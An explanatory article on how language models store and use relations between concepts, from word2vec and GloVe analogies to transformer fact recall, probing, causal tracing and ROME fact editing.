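# How language models represent relations between concepts, and how specialist networks are attached to them

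## What does it mean for a language model to store relations between concepts?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Most are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building large language models. Neural networks learn by strengthening and weakening the connections between their nodes in response to training data, as Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) explains. A good model continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" even though nobody typed in the fact that he was a trumpeter, so it must hold something that links the man to the instrument.

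A common explanation is that training stores the relations between concepts in a language model's representations of tokens, the words and word pieces it handles, and that developers then add specialist networks to make the model more useful.

Popular accounts have made the first sentence familiar. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* describes the long list of numbers behind each word as part of a system that encodes "mathematical relationships between words". Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, present the same lists as points in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together. (Both articles go on to qualify the picture.) The two sentences pack together at least four claims, and evidence can bear on each of them alone:

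- The model learns relations from text, without anyone supplying them as rules.
- Those relations sit in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that stand for tokens.
- The model uses them when it predicts the next word.
- Further abilities come from separate specialist networks.

A model might learn from text that Davis played the trumpet but keep that fact outside the vectors for his name. Or the vectors might carry a relation that no later step of the computation uses. The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that the vectors then do not represent the relation, because a relation between two vectors stands for a relation between two things only if some operation uses it. So "store" can mean that an observer can extract the relation or, in a stronger sense that the common explanation requires, that the model's own computation uses it.

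### Triples, distances and directions

Tokens and concepts do not match one to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. The word "bank" can express two concepts, a financial institution and the side of a river, while "Miles Davis" is one concept expressed in two words.

Researchers usually write a relation between concepts as a fact triple of the form (subject, relation, object). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba). The format is very flexible, and people used it in databases and symbolic AI long before language models. How to represent a triple in a neural network is much less clear,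 and the paper points to surveys that list more than 40 techniques. Many of these turn the subject and the object into vectors **s** and **o** and look for a function *R* for each relation, such that *R*(**s**) ≈ **o** whenever the triple holds. In a linear relational embedding, *R* multiplies **s** by a matrix and adds an offset. Triples are the researchers' notation, and a language model may or may not contain anything that corresponds to the relation term.

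Vectors can express a relation through distance or direction, and Lee and Trott's comparison with a map shows both. In degrees north and west, Washington lies at (38.9, 77), New York at (40.7, 74) and London at (51.5, 0.1). If these coordinates are treated as plain numbers, Washington is about 3.5 units from New York and about 78 from London. Distance can express that two things are close without expressing how they are connected. Direction can carry more information. Subtracting Washington's coordinates from New York's gives (1.8, −3), a step to the north and east. If the same step led from every musician's vector to the vector for that musician's instrument, that step would be a candidate for the relation "plays the instrument".

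The map comparison is imperfect because latitude and longitude identify places on the Earth, whereas a model's coordinates, as Quanta Magazine notes, refer only to each other.

### "Miles Davis plays the" inside a transformer

Before the network runs, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens. The lecture slides *Neural Mechanics Week 1* (Bau, 2026) show one token for each of the four words. The tokenizer gives every token an integer ID, which doesn't encode how that token relates to others. Sebastian Raschka explains that ID 500 is no more closely related to ID 501 than to ID 20, because the integer only picks out a row in a table. A developer could shuffle all the IDs, reorder the model's tables to match, and get exactly the same predictions. Byte pair encoding, a common method for choosing the tokens, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols,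 so it may produce the token "er" without any information that "er" is sometimes a suffix.

The row that the ID picks out is the token's embedding. Bau says 50,000 or 150,000 rows are typical. Each row has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine. The embedding of "Davis" is the same vector whether the prompt is about Miles Davis or Bette Davis.

From here on the model keeps one vector at each token position, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"; engineers also call it the feed-forward part). Both add their output to the hidden state. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, layer ℓ does this:

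$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Applying them over and over gives the hidden state after all $L$ layers as one long sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right)$$

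Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the sum instead of overwriting it, they can much more easily ask how much a particular layer contributed to a prediction.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the hidden state at "the", it takes the dot product of the query there with the key at that position and each earlier one, divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts them into shares that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its share, adds the results, and multiplies the total by another matrix to get the update. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 per layer. One head could carry information from "Davis" to "the".

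Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the hidden state at "Miles" therefore contains nothing from "Davis", and the hidden state at "Davis" contains nothing from "plays the". If the state at "Davis" holds anything about a trumpet, the model computed it without the later words that bring up instruments. The last token of a name is the first position at which the model can have processed the whole name, and Hernandez and colleagues take their subject vectors from there.

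The MLP layer works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The first matrix usually expands the hidden state into a much longer vector. The function σ then acts on each number in that vector. One common choice of σ sets negative numbers to zero. The second matrix returns the result to the original length.

After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state at "the" to predict the next word. It normalises this state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Ideally, "trumpet" gets the highest probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

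### Embeddings, weights and hidden states

The common explanation is that a language model stores relations between concepts in its "token representations", which could mean the embeddings or the hidden states. The model could also store them in the weights of its attention and MLP layers.

Embeddings are themselves weights, since training sets them and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. They can hold only what is true of a token in general. That may work for a relation like the one between "dog" and "cat", but it works poorly for facts about Miles Davis, because his surname has the same embedding as every other Davis's.

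The layers contain far more weights than the embedding table. Lee and Trott count about 1.2 billion weights in each MLP layer of the largest GPT-3 and 116 billion in all its MLP layers together, out of a total of 175 billion. An embedding table with 50,000 rows of GPT-3's width has roughly 0.6 billion. This difference in size doesn't establish where a particular fact is stored, but it makes the embedding table unlikely to hold most of what a model has learned. A relation stored in the layers' weights would be a disposition to produce certain updates, rather than a position like a point on a map. For example, given a hidden state for Miles Davis, the matrices would produce an update that favours "trumpet".

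A model computes its hidden states afresh for each prompt and keeps them only while it runs. They can hold information retrieved from the weights as well as information supplied by the prompt. If a user writes "In this story Miles Davis plays the tuba", the weights do not change, so the model can only store the new relation in its hidden states. Bau similarly distinguishes short-term contextual memory, which he associates with attention, from long-term parametric memory, which he associates with the MLP layers.

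The explanation can therefore be right about one of these places and wrong about another. For example, "The model stores the relation in the vector for Davis" describes long-term storage if "vector" means the embedding, but a temporary result if it means a hidden state.

### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property from hidden states. To find out whether the hidden state at "Davis" encodes the musician's instrument, a researcher would collect the hidden states for many musicians' names and label each with the right instrument. Following the procedure in Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), the researcher would then train the probe on half the examples and measure its accuracy on the other half. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds an offset.

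A probe's high accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that the model itself recovers it, since the information may be left over from earlier processing. A powerful probe can also compute the property from other clues. One safeguard is the control task, which trains the same probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it.

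To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers intervene by changing a hidden state or a weight and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a set of course notes, describes the standard version, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its hidden states, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with a chosen hidden state swapped in from the first run. If the output moves from "Berlin" to "Paris", that state is sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. To test whether the model needs a state, the researcher replaces it with noise or zeros.

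A single successful patch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher may have moved several correlated pieces of information at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that removal destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples. A null result is also inconclusive, because the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

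Causal interventions can also create hidden states that the network never produces naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with hidden states that normally fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore the difference. In other cases the artificial state activates pathways that are normally inactive, and the output may still appear to confirm the hypothesis.

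The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring words. It requires no training or changes to the model. Bau's slides show the result for "Miles Davis plays the" in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the words he tracks at the final position, "Miles" scores highest from layer 23 to layer 29, "horn" at layer 30 and "trumpet" at layer 31.

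The words the lens reads out don't necessarily form a train of thought. The lens assumes that earlier layers use the same format as the last one, and they may not. Even where the format fits, the readout shows which words a hidden state favours, not whether later layers rely on them. Seeing "horn" followed by "trumpet" also doesn't show whether the model used anything like the relation "plays the instrument" along the way. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the hidden state by an averaged derivative of the later layers to estimate how the state tends to influence the output from that position onward. Barez and colleagues note that it still works mainly one token at a time, which makes it awkward for concepts that span several.

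### Attached networks and built-in parts

In the second half of the common explanation, "bolt on" means attaching a network to a language model that developers have already trained. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook describes a simple case, the task-specific "head", which takes the trained model's output as its input and learns, say, to sort documents into categories. While training the head, developers freeze most of the original model's weights or adjust them only slightly. If they freeze all of them, they can later remove the head and recover the original model unchanged.

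Unlike attached networks, attention and MLP layers are trained together from the start, on the same text and for the same goal, so each adapts to the others. One of these parts may well specialise, for example in linking pronouns to nouns, but that does not make it an attachment. The same applies to a mixture of experts, which Barez and colleagues class as a variant of the MLP block despite its name.

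The tokenizer doesn't fit either description neatly. Developers usually train it before the model and then leave it fixed, but it is not a neural network, and the model cannot run without it. A probe is more similar to an attached head. Both learn from the hidden states of a finished model, and a linear probe can have exactly the same form as a simple classification head. However, researchers use the probe's accuracy as a measurement, while developers use the head's output to perform a task.

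## How does predicting text put word relations into vectors?

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. Quanta Magazine gives the example "I hired a pet sitter to feed my ____", where "dog" and "cat" both fit but "chair" does not. A program can therefore predict words better by giving "dog" and "cat" similar vectors, because what it learns about one carries over to the other.

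This explains why related words end up close together, but not why the step from "man" to "woman" should be roughly the same as the one from "king" to "queen". Researchers understand these parallel steps best in word2vec and GloVe, two methods from 2013 and 2014 that learn a fixed vector for each word. Neither has attention or MLP layers, so any relation they learn has to be in the vectors.

### Word2vec and GloVe

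*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two designs behind word2vec. Most of the later theory concerns one of them, skip-gram, which is trained to predict the words within a few places of each word in a text. For "plays" in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", those words are "Miles", "Davis", "the" and "trumpet". Each word has one vector, **w**, for when it is the centre word and another, **c**, for when it is a neighbour. The predictions depend only on the dot products **w** · **c** between the centre word's **w** and possible neighbours' **c**.

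Computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step is slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws *k* random words as fake neighbours and adjusts the vectors to tell real from fake. It maximises

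$$\log \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i)$$

where σ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the dot products of real pairs and lowers those of fake ones. The program also skips many occurrences of words like "the", which appear near almost everything. Nobody tells it what a capital city is, but "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" still gives a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

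Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this training aims at. Take a single word *w* and a single neighbour *c*, in a text with |*D*| pairs of neighbours. The pair turns up as a real example #(*w*, *c*) times and as a fake one about *k* · #(*w*) · #(*c*) / |*D*| times. The best that any classifier can do is to set its log-odds to the logarithm of the ratio of these two counts. In word2vec the log-odds are the dot product, so

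$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, an older measure of how strongly two words attract each other:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose "Davis" and "trumpet" each make up one word in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in a given order in about one pair of neighbouring words in a million. If they actually appear in one pair in 50,000, they co-occur 20 times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log 20, or about 3. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that co-occur less often than chance have a negative PMI. So word2vec's training pushes the vectors towards a table of co-occurrence statistics, although it never counts anything.

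GloVe starts from the counts directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is only 0.085. The ratios for "water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96) are close to one, because "water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither. The ratios pick out what distinguishes ice from steam much better than the raw probabilities do. Pennington and colleagues therefore looked for vectors whose differences encode these ratios:

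$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{ice}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{steam}})\cdot\mathbf{c}_k = \log\frac{P(k\mid\text{ice})}{P(k\mid\text{steam})}$$

GloVe fits the dot product of each pair of word vectors, plus an adjustable constant for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's co-occurrence count. It gives rare pairs less weight because their counts are noisy.

### Why the vectors keep the strongest patterns

Levy and Goldberg's formula holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions to match every entry in the table. The table for a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million entries, and word vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions, so training has to compress the table.

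Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which parts survive. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation, used one vector per word instead of two, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. With these changes they could solve the training process exactly. The approximated method fits the dot products between word vectors to this table:

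$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The numerator measures how far the co-occurrence of two words departs from chance, and the denominator normalises the result. When a pair co-occurs about as often as expected by chance, $M^\star$ is close to the PMI. The two differ most for words that never appear together, where the PMI is minus infinity and $M^\star$ is −2.

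A symmetric table like this one is a sum of patterns called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector $v_k$ assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how much that pattern contributes:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, v_k(i)\, v_k(j)$$

Vectors with *d* dimensions can represent only *d* of these patterns. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, keeping the *d* patterns with the largest eigenvalues gives the smallest total squared error, provided those eigenvalues are not negative. Coordinate *k* of word *i* is then $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k(i)$, up to a rotation of the whole space.

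If the initial vectors are small, the model also learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first. When trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, it first learned patterns corresponding to biography, government and geography. The words closest to the biography pattern were names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank". Later patterns were harder to interpret, and by the hundredth they had no obvious theme.

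Real word2vec behaves much like the approximation. It scored 68.0% on a standard analogy test, compared with 65.1% for the simplified method and 66.3% for vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed directly from $M^\star$. Vectors computed from the PMI table scored only 8.4%, because word pairs that rarely co-occur have large negative values in it and the fit uses too much of its capacity on them. Replacing the negative values with zero raised the score to 50.6%. So PMI is the right target for word2vec with unlimited dimensions, but it does not predict well what word2vec learns with 200 dimensions.

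### King, man, woman and queen

Suppose each word had just two attributes, royalty and gender. Give royal words a 1 in the first place and other words a −1, and give masculine words a 1 in the second place and feminine words a −1. "King" is then (1, 1), "man" is (−1, 1) and "woman" is (−1, −1). The famous analogy becomes

$$(1,1) - (-1,1) + (-1,-1) = (1,-1)$$

which is royal and feminine, or "queen". The four words are the corners of a parallelogram.

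But word2vec isn't given these coordinates, so a theory has to explain how co-occurrence produces the parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gave an exact condition for linear analogies but assumed that the vectors reproduce the whole co-occurrence table. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a generative model that also covers compressed vectors. The model represents each word as a list of *d* attributes with values 1 or −1, and each attribute independently makes the word more or less likely to appear near others. The model multiplies one factor per attribute to find how much more often than chance two words co-occur.

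In a made-up example with the neighbour "prince", being royal multiplies a word's co-occurrence with "prince" by 1.5, and not being royal multiplies it by 0.5. Having the same gender as "prince" multiplies it by 1.2, and not having the same gender multiplies it by 0.8.

| Word | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio to chance | PMI (log of ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
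| man | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| woman | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| queen | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 |

In the last column, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is 0.59 + 0.51 − 0.92 = 0.18, the value for "queen". The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, and subtracting "man" from "king" cancels the gender term. The same cancellation happens for every other neighbour, so the four words' rows in the PMI table form a parallelogram. The learned vectors also form one, because each coordinate of a word's vector is a weighted sum of the entries in its row, with the same weights for every word.

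Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain four observations about real word vectors:

- The leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table already separate aspects of meaning.
- Analogies become more accurate as the vectors include more of these eigenvectors, and then level off.
- They work better with PMI than with the raw ratios.
- They survive when researchers delete from the data every co-occurrence of the word pairs concerned, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman".

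In the model, the PMI table contains little more than one pattern per attribute, so the leading eigenvectors encode the attributes. Accuracy levels off once the vectors have enough dimensions for all of them. The raw ratios also contain patterns for products of attributes, which don't fit the parallelogram. For example, the product of royalty and gender is 1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "man" and "queen", so king minus man plus woman gives 3 instead of the −1 for "queen".

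Analogies survive even after deleting the word pairs that differ only in gender. This is the most surprising of these findings, since it means the vectors don't get gender from sentences that mention kings and queens together. With eight attributes the model has 256 words, and the deletion changes only one of the 256 entries in each word's row, so the word's gender still affects the rest of the row.

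To test this on real text, Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words and ran the 19,544 analogies in Mikolov and colleagues' test set. PMI gave better results than the raw ratios, and deleting the relevant pairs made little difference until the vectors had many dimensions. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show that real words consist of independent yes-or-no attributes. The team calls the model a great simplification, noting that words like "bank" have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies.

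### What the analogy test leaves out

In the usual test, the program computes king minus man plus woman, then finds the nearest word, excluding "king", "man" and "woman". Mikolov and colleagues stated this important rule in both of their 2013 papers, but popular retellings often leave it out.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule that excludes the starting word from the possible answers. The nearest word was then the starting word in 93% of cases. In the royal example, the answer would be "king" even after adding the step from "man" to "woman".

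Linzen also tried methods that ignore or reverse the step. For singular and plural nouns, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction was right 45% of the time. Success on plurals may therefore show only that "banana" and "bananas" are close together. Averaged over all categories, however, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the step does improve accuracy.

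Accuracy also varies widely by relation. Linzen's results ranged from 13% to 90%, high for capitals and comparatives and low for currencies. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) lists synonyms and antonyms among the hardest relations, and *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, cites findings that accuracy falls when the related words are less similar.

Some of these failures are unavoidable. If adding the same vector to "hot" gave "cold" and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", the vector would have to be zero. If adding one vector to any musician gave exactly the right instrument, Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong would need identical vectors, because both map to "trumpet". Such relations can still work approximately, since a nearest-word search tolerates some error. Relations that go from one item to many work even less well. Linzen's accuracy on American cities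 fell from 69% to 17% when he asked for a city given its state instead of the state given the city.

The main reply to the criticism is that a bad test doesn't make the conclusion false. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that researchers should stop using the standard test, whose score depends mostly on how similar the starting word is to the correct answer. They also point out that the vectors may encode the categories "country" and "capital" without encoding which capital belongs to which country. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, France to Paris and China to Beijing will be roughly parallel, but so will France to Beijing and China to Paris.

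An alternative measure compares how parallel the steps are in real word pairs and in shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means the real steps are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means they are always more parallel. By this measure, several popular sets of word vectors encode relations from a 40-relation benchmark, although the separation into categories may explain part of the earlier success.

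The reply seems right to me only in a qualified form: consistent directions exist, but they are weaker than the famous equation suggests.

Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation for the weakness. The steps for a relation such as past tense share a common direction, built from a few leading patterns, plus a random part that differs from word pair to word pair. As training adds patterns, the vectors first capture more of the common direction, then mostly more noise. Relations with a stronger common direction get higher analogy scores.

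### What changes in a transformer

Like skip-gram, a transformer scores words with a dot product, but it uses the hidden state at the last position instead of one word's fixed vector. Skip-gram learns that "Davis" and "trumpet" tend to appear near each other. A transformer can also use word order, and can use "Miles" to identify which Davis the text is about.

The table behind the predictions therefore needs a row for every possible stretch of preceding text, instead of one for every word. Most long stretches occur only once, if at all, so the model can't learn a separate vector for each and has to compute one with its layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the earlier analysis to a simplified version of this task, in which concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the training data's statistics. The exact results for word2vec don't cover the layers of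 a real transformer.

Even so, simple co-occurrence seems to shape the representations in large models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used co-occurrence statistics to predict how related words should be arranged, for example that the months form a circle. The predictions matched both word vectors and the internal representations of large language models. The paper also cites evidence that language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, which would explain why later learning builds on this arrangement. The match alone doesn't show that the models use this arrangement.

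### How directions become parallel during training

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study how parallel directions develop during training. Their basic case is a small network without nonlinear functions, which learns about objects that are square or round and red or blue. They subtract the average vector for red circles from that for red squares, do the same for the blue shapes, and take the cosine of the angle between the two differences. This cosine, α, is 1 when the directions are parallel. Comparing king minus queen with man minus woman works the same way.

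At the end of training, α depends on how strongly the data mix the two concepts:

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the target outputs. An interaction is a pattern like royalty times gender, which groups "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen". If both ratios are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. If either is zero, the directions become perfectly parallel.

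When the concept outweighs the interaction in the data and α starts below its final value, α rises past that value during training and then falls back to it. With very small initial weights, α gets close to 1 and stays there for a long time, so a network that stops training then can look perfectly regular even though further training would make it less regular. Depth helps if the outputs separate the concepts more cleanly than the inputs do.

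Next-token prediction is a harder case, because the next word is only one of many that could have followed. Yang and colleagues note that this can make $\nu_y$ too large to ignore, in which case parallel directions depend more on regularities in the input.

Small image-recognition networks behaved as the theory predicts when the researchers varied their initial weights and depth. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, to test a different prediction, that nonlinear functions make directions less parallel. They took 18 relations between languages, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre", and removed the nonlinear function from one MLP layer. The directions became more parallel for all 18 relations, but the accuracy of linear probes on new examples rose by only about one percentage point on average. Because Gemma had already been trained, the test provides little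 evidence about how its directions formed.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) follows transformers as they train on an artificial task. They first learned the facts in the training data, then how to combine them, and only later how to solve analogies between categories. Analogical reasoning appeared after the embeddings of corresponding items in different categories had lined up. It depended heavily on the data and training settings, and larger models were not always better at it. A transformer can therefore learn the facts in two domains well before it represents what their relations have in common.

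## Where does a model keep a fact, and how does it recall it?

"Davis" has the same embedding in every prompt, so when a transformer continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", its layers must add the information that links Miles Davis to the trumpet. The standard account has three stages. At the last token of the subject's name, the early and middle MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state. Information about the relation, here "plays the", reaches the last position of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then extract the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state and move it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

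Researchers developed this account between 2021 and 2023 from experiments on models that are small and old by today's standards. Later work mostly supports the outline but has not settled how the model stores the attributes.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The account started from a way of reading the MLP equation. Apart from the constant $b_2$, an MLP layer's output is a sum with one term for each of its neurons:

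$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot h + b_i)\,v_i$$

The key $k_i$ is row *i* of the first matrix, and it determines which hidden states activate the neuron. The value $v_i$ is column *i* of the second matrix, and it is the vector that the neuron adds when it is active. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.)

Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer, collected the 25 stretches of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked annotators to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one for every neuron. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as a particular last word, while those in the upper layers responded more to topics. In the upper layers, the words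 a value favoured matched the actual next word more often than chance.

This made MLP layers a plausible place for facts, but it didn't show that the model needs them to recall any particular fact.

### Causal tracing and fact editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they save every hidden state. In the second, they add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its saved value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

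They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. When they restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately at that token, the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

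A further test supported the role of the MLP layers. When the researchers restored an early hidden state but held the MLP outputs at that position to their noisy values, the restoration had little effect. Holding the attention outputs to their noisy values did not weaken the effect in the same way. The early states therefore help mainly through what the middle MLP layers compute from them.

If a middle MLP layer stores the fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues treated the layer's second matrix *W* as a linear associative memory, which returns a vector *v* when multiplied by a vector *k*. Here *k* is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, instead of one neuron's key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, called ROME, proceeds as follows:

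- It averages the activation pattern for "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end in the name, which gives $k_*$.
- It searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
- It changes *W* so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to the other stored pairs.

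The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original.

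ROME's success shows that changing one middle layer is enough to change an answer. It is weaker evidence that the original fact was stored in that layer, because a new entry can override an old one without replacing it. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then found that the layers causal tracing singled out for a fact were not the best ones to edit.

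### The three stages of recall

Causal tracing locates important states but doesn't show how information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention. If the last position can't attend to the subject in certain layers, it can't receive information directly from the subject in those layers. For each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, they used about 1,200 facts that the model got right and blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time.

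Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers cut the probability by 35–45%. So the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject, even when the subject comes first in the sentence.

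To see what the subject's hidden state contained by then, they applied the logit lens and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers supply most of these attributes. Switching off the MLP or attention updates in ten consecutive layers showed that the early MLP layers are the main source.

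The Wikipedia measure is rough because a word can appear in an article about someone without being a fact about them. It also doesn't explain the other half of the list. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Jakarta" and "Indonesia" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The enriched hidden state seems to contain both facts and loose associations, and the model still has to select from them.

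Attention heads make that selection in about 70% of the cases. The heads often store mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so attention does more than move a finished answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found that the answer often comes from several contributions, none of which would be enough alone. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scores highest because both groups raise its score.

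In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) examined the middle stage in a newer model, Mistral-7B. They traced the effects of the subject and the relation separately at the last position. The first few layers showed neither effect, layers 4 to 15 showed only the relation's effect, and layers 16 to 31 showed both.

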